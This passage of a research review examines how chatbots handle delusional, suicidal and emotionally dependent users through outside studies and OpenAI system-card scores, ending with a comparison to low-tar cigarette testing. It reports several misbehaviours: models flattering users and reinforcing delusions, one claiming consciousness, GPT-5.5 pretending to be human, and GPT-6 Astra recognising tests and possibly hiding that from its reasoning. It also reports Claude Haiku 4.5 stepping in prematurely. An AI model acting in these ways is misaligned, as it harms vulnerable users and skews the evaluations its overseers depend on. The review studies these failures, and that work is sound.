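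The weaker models failed even though they detected the user's distress. When the researchers asked them to rate it, they called it moderate almost as often in delusional conversations as in the others, but they did less about it. Near the end of the conversations, when users were talking about harming themselves or others, the downloadable model OLMo-3-7B directed them to support in 37% of replies if there was no delusion, but in only 8% if there was one.

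*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) examined how soon a model treats strange experiences as a possible illness. The researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, meant to represent one a day, from an invented man who is isolated, short of sleep and increasingly suspicious of technology. Four psychology students rated every reply. The table pairs older models with newer ones from the same company.

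| Model | First day it raised a possible mental health problem | Days it advised taking a break from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 |

The newer model raised the problem sooner in three of the four pairs, and Gemini went from never raising it to raising it late. Sterna and colleagues ran only one conversation per model, so small differences mean little, but a two-week gap is hard to attribute to chance.

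GPT-5.1 Instant never advised the man to take a break from using it, even after it had settled on a clinical explanation. Instead, it reassured him and offered to help. Such a reply may weaken his delusion but increase his dependence on the chatbot, because it encourages him to use the chatbot to deal with his illness.

Intervening early also has a downside. Claude Haiku 4.5 told the man to step away on the third day, when he had reported only mild oddities, and Sterna and colleagues consider this premature. Many people sleep badly and notice a strange coincidence. If a chatbot tells them all to see a professional, some will switch to one that doesn't.

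### Replies to people at risk of suicide

Chatbots have also become safer for suicidal users, at least when the danger is obvious. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports on tests that Transluce, a nonprofit, published in August 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. The tests covered 77 model versions, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026).

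The leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or to reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help write things like a farewell note or a story about suicide, even when the user's distress should have been clear. Many replies advised the user to seek support but also supplied the material they had asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which more often supplied it with no warning, but adding a hotline number to a finished farewell note gives the user little protection.

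This also makes the test results harder to interpret, because that reply would pass a test that checks only for a mention of outside help but fail one that checks only for harmful content.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a similar weakness. Mpathic, a company, had clinicians design tests for six major models. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to direct questions about suicide but did worse when the signs were subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, called such signs "missed breadcrumbs". In its tests, chatbots often overlooked a psychiatric emergency while pursuing a medical explanation or a side issue.

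GPT-5.4 also handled explicit risk better than GPT-4o in the replays of real conversations. It discouraged self-harm in 70% of its replies, compared with 30% for GPT-4o, and none of its replies facilitated self-harm. The other 30% weren't necessarily dangerous, because the test scores every reply in the chosen conversations and some of the user's messages may not have called for a warning.

### The app and the developer interface

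Most of these researchers test models through a developer interface, which connects a program directly to the model, rather than through the app that people use. This is faster and cheaper than typing into the app, but the app may add its own instructions, filters and memory.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 14 scenarios with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in both the ChatGPT app and the developer interface, making 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model played the user. For the app conversations, research assistants copied each message across by hand and graded the answers.

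Harmful behaviour from GPT-4o was nearly twice as intense through the developer interface as in the app, and the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller, and the app was slightly worse. Researchers therefore can't simply adjust other results from the developer interface up or down to estimate how the app would behave.

In the comparison within the app, which is the most relevant one for users, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply, and it flattered users more often than it challenged them. The two human graders agreed only moderately, but the main results were the same whichever grader's scores the researchers used.

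Kirgis and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour when tested through the developer interface. By early October, the same scenarios produced roughly the reverse. This change was an improvement, but a model could also get worse without a change of name, and published test results would then no longer describe the model in use.

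Protection against delusion got worse between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but by GPT-5.4 it was far better than it had been in GPT-4 Turbo. In several independent tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from late 2025 onwards reinforced delusions much less than GPT-4o did. The improvement came after lawsuits and press reports about users in crisis. It seems to depend on whether a company works on the problem, so it may not continue, and the cheaper Gemini model shows that a new release can still be worse than the old one. The evidence on affection is less encouraging, because the newest Claude model tested was the most affectionate of the three.

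### What 350 more messages do

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Since then, long conversations have become easier. The original ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words of conversation at a time, and some models can now take in more than 700,000. Most of the tests above used no more than 20 messages or turns, although people in delusional spirals often exchange thousands.

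*DelusionEval* tested the effect of context length on GPT-5.4 by adding up to 400 earlier messages from the same real chat before each stretch of conversation. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

Long conversations might make a model's replies worse simply because they contain more bad replies for it to imitate. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of length while holding constant how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised the share of relational replies by about six percentage points and of delusional replies by about four, and lowered the share that discouraged harm by about four. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on replies that helped users to harm themselves or others.

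Even with the longer context, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-4o in short stretches. For these users, choosing the newer model mattered more than keeping the conversation short. The exact figures are uncertain, though, because the self-harm stretches come from only six people and the long-context results exclude conversations with fewer than 350 earlier messages to add.

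The test may also partly reflect another model's mistakes, because about half of the extra messages are chatbot replies that GPT-5.4 didn't write, most of them probably by GPT-4o. A model tends to stay consistent with what it has apparently said before, so these replies pull GPT-5.4 towards GPT-4o's behaviour. If GPT-5.4 had conducted the conversation from the start, the same tendency might help it stay cautious. The result applies best to someone who continues an old conversation after the company has replaced the model, which does happen.

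### Why safer models can grow more cautious

In another experiment, a long conversation history made some models safer. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same conversation between GPT-5 Instant and "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man played by a researcher. Over 116 turns, Lee comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation that he can edit. The chatbot takes the name Anima, claims to be conscious and helps him keep a log of the evidence.

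The researchers then sent each model a set of test messages in which Lee, for example, wanted to stop his medication or cut off his family. They sent 12 of these messages with no conversation history, again after the first 50 turns, and again after all 116. Human raters scored each reply for risk and for safety, both from 0 to 3, without knowing which model had written it.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 and then 2.12 as the history grew. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08, and Grok 4.1 Fast's was already 1.65 with no history. But GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer. GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns and stayed high, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 1.96 to 2.79.

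Without the conversation history, GPT-5.2 tended to take Lee's talk of a simulation as philosophy or metaphor. When it could see his earlier statements, it treated them as warning signs. After the full 116 turns, it quoted one of them back to him as a sign that he was relying on it too much. Claude typically stopped the conversation, dropped the name Anima and apologised for helping to build the belief. GPT-5 Instant had written the chatbot's side of the original conversation in September 2025, and GPT-5.2, released only three months later, resisted the delusion.

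Gemini's replies show that a model can discourage harm and still reinforce the delusion. When Lee hinted at suicide as a way to leave the simulation, Gemini told him that he was both hardware and software, and that destroying the hardware would cut the connection. If Lee decided that the chatbot had misunderstood the simulation's rules, he would have no reason to listen. Claude sometimes made the same mistake after the full 116 turns. It warned Lee against recruiting followers but told him, "The ledger is real. Our resonance is real."

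These results seem to conflict with the replays, in which more context made GPT-5.4 less protective. One possible explanation is that Nicholls and colleagues compared a long history with none, while the replays already included up to 20 messages before the researchers added more. Some history may help a model recognize that a user is ill, but much more may make it less likely to resist the user's delusions. Claude's safety score fits this pattern. It fell from 2.79 after 50 turns to 2.47 after 116, although a difference that small could be chance.

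The conversations also differ in content. Lee's beliefs become more extreme as the story goes on, so a longer history contains clearer warning signs. Nicholls and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of length from the effect of what Lee says. Real logs also cover work, meals and family plans, and the warning signs may be hundreds of messages apart. The replays use real logs, so they are probably the better guide to what happens late in a long conversation. The experiment with Lee is better evidence that a model can recover after a bad start.

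The ChatGPT app also became more cautious over a short conversation. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o's referrals to outside help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's kept increasing until near the end of the 20 turns.

A more cautious chatbot won't necessarily make users less attached to it. After 116 turns, Claude's replies were the warmest in the experiment, scoring 2.80 out of 3, even as Claude urged Lee to call a friend or go to a hospital. That warmth might make a real user more willing to take the advice, or it might give them another reason to keep talking to the chatbot. Testing only the replies can't show which, because Lee is not a real patient and never reacts to them.

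### Can better instructions stop the decline?

A system prompt is the easiest way to make a weak model safer, and *Lost in Delusion* tested several on the four downloadable models. Asking the models to assess the user's distress before replying made them less likely to help with something harmful in ordinary conversations, but most of that benefit disappeared when the user was delusional.

A more specific instruction worked better. It had the model assess whether the user held delusional beliefs, then write itself advice on how to respond, before replying. The models then confirmed delusions less, but still intervened less often than they did with users who had no delusion. The approach also depended on the model detecting the delusion. One of the four models missed 80% of delusional messages, while another flagged delusions in 62% of messages that contained none.

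Having the model summarise the conversation before each reply cut the odds of a safety intervention by about 40%. The researchers suggest this happened because the summaries repeated the user's beliefs. Products that use summaries to remember long conversations could have the same problem. A summary limited to warning signs, like the safety summaries OpenAI has introduced for suicide and violence, might not have this effect, but the experiment didn't test one.

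The longer a model had gone along with a delusional premise, the less likely it was to intervene when the user reached a crisis, which helps to explain the decline. When distressed users had no delusion, going along with what they said was linked to slightly more intervention. A safeguard that waits for an explicit mention of suicide may come too late, after dozens of replies that each seemed harmless. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided this by acting early. In conversations that escalated at an even pace, it directed 67% of delusional users to support at the first sign of mild distress.

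So protection still weakens during a conversation, even though the best models start with much more of it than GPT-4o did. *SimAI* (November 2026) also found safety failures in prolonged conversations with vulnerable simulated users. Its simulated patients follow a map of how their thoughts, emotions and behaviour affect one another. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed these patients and found them more authentic than those from the comparison systems.

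The models in *DelusionEval* and *Lost in Delusion* all date from before the summer of 2026, so their scores may not apply to later releases. Neither test includes memory across separate conversations, which could let one bad exchange affect later chats. The longest replays, at about 420 messages, are also short compared with many real delusional spirals.

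## What do developers' own tests show from release to release?

Developers test their models before release, often on private conversations that outside researchers never see, but these tests can miss serious problems. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

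### How a sycophantic update passed the checks

OpenAI tunes its models with several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like a reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

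Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on standard test questions, and the results were generally good. Its safety tests focused mostly on malicious users, and it had no release test for sycophancy. It then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over theirs, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

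The trial with users had the same weakness as the new reward signal. Both measured whether people liked the replies, so a model that had become better at pleasing people was likely to do well.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if trials with users looked good.

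### The mental health and emotional reliance tests

OpenAI published its first scores for delusion and dependence in October 2025, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's safety tests. The mental health test covers users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. In both tests, the model replies to a difficult conversation, and a second model judges whether the reply breaks OpenAI's policies.

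OpenAI's "not unsafe" score is the percentage of replies that don't break the policies. This is a minimum standard. If the man who keeps seeing the grey van asked what it meant, a reply that changed the subject would probably pass, though it would do little to help him.

The test conversations are much harder than normal ones because OpenAI chose cases that its existing models had handled badly. According to the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), most are very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models, much like the replays in *DelusionEval*.

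OpenAI used the tests to compare the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the October update. The mental health score rose from 27% to 92.6%, and the emotional reliance score rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. The mental health test contained more than 1,000 conversations, according to the news report *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*.

On these figures, failures fell to about a tenth of their earlier level on mental health and a twentieth on emotional reliance. OpenAI's broader estimate for the same update was a cut of 65 to 80%, which leaves between a fifth and a third of the failures. The tests probably exaggerate the improvement because OpenAI built them from its existing models' mistakes, so those models were bound to score low. But much of the improvement was probably real, since Kirgis and colleagues found a similar reversal in GPT-5's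 behaviour over the same weeks.

The August model had itself improved on GPT-4o. At its launch that month, OpenAI reported that it gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies. A model can achieve that reduction and still fail nearly three-quarters of the hard cases, as this one did, but readers couldn't tell from the percentage alone how many failures remained.

### Scores for the everyday models

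ChatGPT has had fast "Instant" models for everyday conversation and slower "Thinking" models that reason before they answer. The first table covers the everyday models. Its fixed-conversation scores come from the GPT-5.1 addendum and OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2.

In early 2026 OpenAI switched to testing with simulated users, who react to what the chatbot writes. The score became the percentage of all the chatbot's replies that don't break the policies. These scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, and its *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August updates.

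An arrow marks a fall from the row above. Scores under different tests or dates are not comparable.

| Test | Model | Mental health (%) | Emotional reliance (%) | Self-harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conversations | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 25.1 | 68.8 | – |
| Fixed conversations | GPT-5 (October 2025) | 94.4 | 98.6 | – |
| Fixed conversations | GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3 ↓ | 94.5 ↓ | – |
| Fixed conversations | GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.5 | 93.8 ↓ | – |
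| Simulated users, May 2026 card | GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8 | 97.6 | 84.2 |
| Simulated users, May 2026 card | GPT-5.2 Instant | 100.0 | 99.2 | 97.6 |
| Simulated users, May 2026 card | GPT-5.3 Instant | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.4 ↓ |
| Simulated users, May 2026 card | GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9 ↓ | 96.3 ↓ | 91.3 ↓ |
| Simulated users, August 2026 card | GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4 | 98.7 | 81.6 |
| Simulated users, August 2026 card | GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6 | 96.5 ↓ | 83.9 |
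| Simulated users, August 2026 card | GPT-5.5 Instant (May update) | 98.1 ↓ | 98.8 | 85.2 |
| Simulated users, August 2026 card | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | 99.1 | 98.9 | 96.7 |
| Simulated users, August 2026 card | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 98.1 ↓ | 96.1 ↓ | 90.1 ↓ |

The first two rows differ from the scores OpenAI published in October. The August model's emotional reliance score rose from 50.7% to 68.8% in about two weeks, although that model was no longer the default. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change, and the 18-point difference from re-scoring alone is larger than any fall in the table.

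The clearest improvement is in mental health, and most of it came with the October 2025 update. Scores on emotional reliance have gone up and down since then. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October model on both tests. OpenAI had made it more conversational, which may partly explain the drop, given what researchers have found about training for warmth, but OpenAI doesn't say so. GPT-5.2 Instant did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on emotional reliance in fixed conversations but better with simulated users.

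Most of the drops in score are small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI describes only one in this table as statistically significant, the drop in the self-harm score with GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, when the share of failing replies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, released the same day, also scored below the June model on all three tests.

The August card also introduced tests for users under 18, for whom OpenAI has stricter rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.8% on eating disorders, up from 63.5% for the June model, and 92.1% on emotional reliance, down from 93.7%. OpenAI found no statistically significant differences among the teen scores.

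### Scores for the reasoning models

The second table covers the models that reason before they answer. It also uses OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026).

| Test | Model | Mental health (%) | Emotional reliance (%) | Self-harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conversations | GPT-5 Thinking | 46.6 | 81.2 | – |
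| Fixed conversations | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 68.4 | 78.5 ↓ | – |
| Fixed conversations | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 91.5 | 95.5 | – |
| Simulated users, April 2026 card | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3 | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| Simulated users, April 2026 card | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| Simulated users, April 2026 card | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| Simulated users, April 2026 card | GPT-5.5 | 98.1 ↓ | 98.1 ↓ | 93.7 ↓ |
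| Simulated users, July 2026 card | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| Simulated users, July 2026 card | GPT-5.5 | 82.0 ↓ | 91.5 ↓ | 86.8 ↓ |
| Simulated users, July 2026 card | GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1 | 95.3 | 85.6 ↓ |

GPT-5.5 failed in 1.9% of replies on the mental health test at its launch in April, but in 18% according to the July card. OpenAI notes that it takes comparison scores from recent versions of each model and that they may "vary slightly" from the launch scores, but here the failure rate rose more than ninefold. The older models' scores did not change, so a stricter test can't easily explain the rise unless OpenAI re-scored only GPT-5.5. Alternatively, a later version of GPT-5.5 may have been much less safe than the original.

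How GPT-5.6 Sol compares with GPT-5.5 also depends on which GPT-5.5 scores are used as the baseline. Sol's 95.3% on emotional reliance is better than GPT-5.5's July score but worse than its April score. On self-harm, Sol scores either one or eight points below GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, changes the main measure to the "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its replies. This again breaks the series of results, and OpenAI advises against comparing the new scores with those in earlier cards. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety test and better on emotional reliance among teenagers. It also reports significant gains in conversations about self-harm or violence where no single message reveals the danger, an area where outside testers had found earlier chatbots weak.

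### From test scores to real conversations

Even a low failure rate per reply can mean that many conversations contain a failure. On emotional reliance, the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3.9% of replies, compared with 1.1% for the model it replaced. If failures were independent, 55% of 20-reply conversations with Sol would contain at least one, compared with 20% for the earlier model. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both percentages lower. The test also uses simulated users who are deliberately difficult, so neither figure applies to ordinary use.

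For a more realistic estimate, OpenAI samples recent ChatGPT conversations and has the new model rewrite the last reply. It estimated from this that GPT-5.4 Thinking would break the emotional reliance policy in about one reply in 10,000 and the mental health policy in about one in 37,000. If those rates applied to all of ChatGPT's roughly 18 billion weekly messages, the model would fail about 1.7 million times a week on emotional reliance and nearly half a million times on mental health. The real numbers could differ greatly, because this model handled only some of the conversations and other safeguards may have stopped some of the replies.

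Using the same method, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 40% fewer prohibited mental health replies than GPT-5.5, or roughly two in 10,000. That is about seven times the estimate for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but OpenAI changed its method between the two estimates, so the higher figure isn't evidence that the models got worse.

Sampling ordinary prompts can also reveal problems that the difficult tests don't target. *GPT-5.5 The System Card*, an outside commentary, points out that GPT-5.5 pretended to be human more often than its predecessor on these prompts. A chatbot that pretends to be human could encourage attachment without breaking the rules on emotional reliance.

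OpenAI also tries new models on a small share of its real users before a full release. Failures are so rare that these trials can miss a change in the failure rate. If two in every 10,000 replies were bad, a trial with 20,000 replies would contain about four bad ones. A model that failed twice as often would produce about eight, and a difference that small could easily be chance. OpenAI acknowledges that its live measurements have wide margins of error.

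### Errors in grading and tests that become too easy

The automated graders also make mistakes. GPT-5.5 scored only 86.8% on hate speech at its launch, and OpenAI found that this was because the grader had penalised it for translating hateful text, which the company's policies allow. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI traced some apparent failures on self-harm images to the grader as well. OpenAI found both problems by investigating apparent failures. A developer has less reason to look for cases where the grader wrongly passes bad replies, because those errors raise the score.

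Tests can also become too easy. OpenAI introduced simulated users partly because models were doing so well on the old tests, but GPT-5.2 Instant already scored 100% on the new mental health test. *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, another outside commentary, suggests that OpenAI is probably either training its models to do well on its internal tests or taking high scores as proof that it has done enough. The card doesn't show which is true. If OpenAI did train on similar conversations, a high score would be weaker evidence of how the model treats users whose problems take an unfamiliar form.

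### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. While reasoning through a task, GPT-6 Astra sometimes writes about how OpenAI will grade or monitor it, which the company calls "metagaming". OpenAI can count only the cases where the model writes this down. GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, so it could recognise a test without showing it.

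These findings come mainly from tests of whether models stay within their instructions and accept oversight. They don't show that GPT-6 Astra treats a simulated patient better than a real one. But a model may easily tell that a user who grows steadily more delusional over 20 messages is simulated, and if it behaved well only for such users, its score would be misleadingly high. Having the model rewrite replies in real conversations reduces this risk, because the user's messages are genuine. OpenAI itself cautions that a model with no failures in its alignment tests may still be unreliable in other settings.

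### Anthropic's and Google's tests

OpenAI's scores can't show whether ChatGPT is safer than Claude or Gemini. OpenAI bases its tests on its own users' conversations and grades replies against its own policies, so the same score from another company would mean something different. Outside tests such as *DelusionEval* are more useful for comparing companies.

Researchers at Anthropic and Google have also studied effects on users that OpenAI's scores leave out. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that Claude users had acted on distorted beliefs, and Akbulut and colleagues measured how much Gemini changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The number of manipulative techniques Gemini used did not reliably predict the size of those changes. OpenAI's tests similarly count bad replies, so a better score may not mean a matching reduction in harm.

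### Do bad results stop a release?

In August 2026 OpenAI again faced conflicting results. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored significantly lower on the self-harm test, but a trial with real users had found no increase in bad replies. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate why the results differed.

This decision was easier to defend than the one in April 2025, because the new trial tested for bad replies instead of measuring whether people liked the model. But such trials can miss even a doubling of rare failures, so the lack of an increase was weak reassurance. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.1 Instant after it did worse on both of the original tests, and there was some uncertain evidence from the live trial that emotional reliance failures had increased too. Both times, OpenAI released the model and responded to the lower scores with further monitoring and investigation.

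OpenAI has stricter rules for some other dangers. Its Preparedness Framework sets capability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards against severe harm. OpenAI says that when it decided GPT-6 Astra might reach the highest level for hacking, it tightened security even for its own staff and paused work that did not meet the new requirements.

Persuasion no longer has a level of this kind. The first version of the framework, from 2023, included one, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through measures such as its rules for model behaviour and its restrictions on political campaigning. In the cards for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI assesses biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement under the framework. A model could therefore become much more persuasive without triggering the framework's safeguards.

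By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the framework's threshold for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that it could cause severe harm on a large scale. Google must then assess whether its safeguards are adequate before releasing the model widely.

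That threshold fits election interference or mass fraud better than psychological harm. A chatbot could worsen the delusions of a few thousand vulnerable people without being unusually persuasive to anyone else. It could also gradually replace a user's friends without trying to change her mind.

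## Why did low-tar cigarettes fail to reduce harm?

The tar in the average American cigarette fell by 44% between 1968 and 1997, according to the official test, but smokers' risk of lung cancer did not fall with it. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), usually called Monograph 13, gives the fullest account of why. Its contributors could draw on medical research and about 33 million pages of the tobacco companies' internal papers.

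### From the cancer findings to "light" brands

In the 1950s, studies in the United States and Britain linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1953, researchers produced tumours in mice by painting their skin with tar, the particles in smoke other than water and nicotine. Many smokers quit after hearing the news, but most were addicted to nicotine and could not stop or did not want to try. Cigarettes with less tar seemed less likely to give them cancer. Manufacturers added filters and later reduced tar in other ways, such as puffing up the tobacco so that each cigarette held less.

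Health officials encouraged the move to low-tar cigarettes. *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* quotes a 1966 statement in which the US Public Health Service concluded that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine would be less harmful. Companies began to sell "light" brands, which machines measured at roughly 6 to 15 milligrams of tar, and "ultra light" brands, which measured even lower. Between 1968 and 1997, the machine-measured average for cigarettes sold fell from 21.6 to 12.0 milligrams of tar and from 1.35 to 0.89 milligrams of nicotine.

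### The smoking machine

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, used a machine that took one two-second, 35-millilitre puff a minute. Tobacco industry researchers had chosen these values arbitrarily by 1936, when nearly all cigarettes were unfiltered and about the same size.

Across 32 studies, the average puff was 43 millilitres, with 34 seconds between puffs, so a typical smoker drew in about twice as much smoke per minute as the machine did.

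Manufacturers could also easily design cigarettes to suit the machine's fixed routine. The machine stopped 3 millimetres short of the paper band around the filter, so a longer band made it stop earlier and leave tobacco that a person could still smoke. If the paper burned faster, the machine had time for fewer puffs.

The most important design change was ventilation. Manufacturers made rings of tiny holes in the filter, usually 11 to 15 millimetres from the mouth end, so that each puff drew in air that diluted the smoke. The testing machine left the holes uncovered.

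A smoker can make up for the added air by taking a bigger puff:

Extra puff volume needed (%) = 100 × (share of air ÷ share of smoke)

The table applies this formula to someone who would take a 35-millilitre puff from a cigarette with no holes.

| Brand | Air in each puff | Puff needed for the same amount of smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 13% | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Light | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Light | 40% | 58 ml |
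| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

A Marlboro Light smoker can get a full dose by drawing another 10 millilitres per puff. The bigger puff takes little effort because the ventilation holes in the filter also make the smoke milder and the cigarette easier to draw on. A Carlton smoker would need a 206-millilitre puff, which hardly anyone could take, so those who wanted a full dose had to find other ways to get it.

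Some smokers got more smoke from low-tar cigarettes by covering the ventilation holes in the filter with their lips or fingers, often without knowing that the holes were there. In one experiment, covering the holes more than tripled the carbon monoxide that smokers took in from a Carlton but made no difference with a Marlboro Light. For the popular brands, bigger and more frequent puffs probably mattered much more than blocked holes, though blocked holes are a well-known explanation for the failure of light cigarettes.

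Researchers also disagree about how often smokers blocked the holes. Of 135 discarded ultra-light filters, 58% had tar stains that suggested at least some blocking. Industry scientists looked for traces of saliva on 900 British filters and found that lips had covered some or all of the holes on only 15%. Their method couldn't detect holes covered by fingers, and their sample included cigarettes of all strengths, not just ultra-lights.

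### How smokers made up the difference

Compensation is a change in a user's behaviour that restores a dose the product was redesigned to lower. Smokers can compensate by taking bigger, faster or more frequent puffs, inhaling more deeply, covering the filter's ventilation holes, or smoking more cigarettes. Nicotine reaches the brain so quickly that they can adjust from one puff to the next, without intending to, until the cigarette satisfies them. Smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly stable ratio, so smokers who get their usual nicotine also get roughly their usual tar.

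Researchers usually measure compensation through cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine and which stays in the blood longer. In one experiment, ten people smoked cigarettes of different strengths for five days each. With a brand rated at 0.4 milligrams of nicotine, 60% below the usual 1.0, their cotinine fell by only 25%.

Compensation = 1 − (fall in the smoker's intake ÷ fall in the machine's reading)

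In this case it was 1 − (25 ÷ 60), or 58%. A smoker who changed nothing would score 0%, and one who recovered the whole dose would score 100%. The National Cancer Institute also gives a logarithmic version of the formula, which would make the result 68%.

Five days gives smokers little time to get used to a cigarette that someone else has chosen. In the larger trials that lasted for months, smokers made up for about 80% of the reduction in nicotine. Among people who had picked their own brand, there was almost no difference in nicotine intake between brands. The table shows the intake that Jarvis and colleagues estimated from the saliva of 2,031 smokers in England.

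| Average machine reading per cigarette (mg of nicotine) | Smokers' estimated intake per cigarette (mg) |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.17 |
| 0.57 | 1.22 |
| 0.91 | 1.31 |

In machine tests, the strongest group of brands delivered more than six times as much nicotine as the weakest group, but people who smoked the strongest brands took in only 12% more nicotine per cigarette than those who smoked the weakest. Smokers of the weakest brands took in about eight times as much as the tests measured.

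Some smokers of weaker cigarettes did take in less nicotine. In several studies, smokers of the very weakest brands had about 30% less cotinine than other smokers, but few people bought those brands. Another study measured 62 people before and after they chose to switch to a weaker cigarette. Their cotinine fell by about 20%, but so did the number of cigarettes they smoked. Each cigarette gave them as much nicotine as before, so their cotinine fell because they smoked less, not because they had changed brands.

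### Cigarettes that delivered more on demand

Smokers can compensate easily only if the cigarette is elastic, meaning that it can deliver much more tar and nicotine when someone smokes it harder. Tobacco engineers also used "elastic" in a narrower sense, for a cigarette whose tar rises faster than the size of the puff. For example, a puff twice as large might deliver three times as much tar.

Manufacturers had a commercial reason to want elastic cigarettes, because they had learned that people stopped buying brands that really did deliver less nicotine. Their internal papers show that they also knew elasticity made the official figures misleading. A Philip Morris study in 1975 found that Marlboro smokers took in no less smoke when they switched to Marlboro Lights. An undated memo from British American Tobacco recommended a cigarette that would fall within a given tar band on the machine but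 "in human hands, can exceed this tar banding". The tobacco often held plenty of nicotine. Brands rated at 0.1 milligrams of nicotine contained about 9 to 11 milligrams, much like the average American cigarette.

Other designs were possible. In 1978 a scientist at British American Tobacco explained that if air entered through porous paper instead of holes in the filter, puffing harder would deliver less smoke, not more. Company papers also describe filters that removed particular poisons, and tobacco treated with palladium to reduce the carcinogens in the smoke. But the companies never brought such a cigarette to market with scientific proof that it was less harmful. According to the National Cancer Institute, this was because they insisted that smoking did not cause disease, so they could not advertise a safer cigarette without admitting that the others were dangerous.

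Barclay, a cigarette made by Brown & Williamson, had a filter with plastic channels that smokers could easily crush or block with their lips. In machine tests, it yielded 1 milligram of tar, but smokers got much more. Other tobacco companies complained to the FTC, and the courts agreed that the test could not properly rate this filter.

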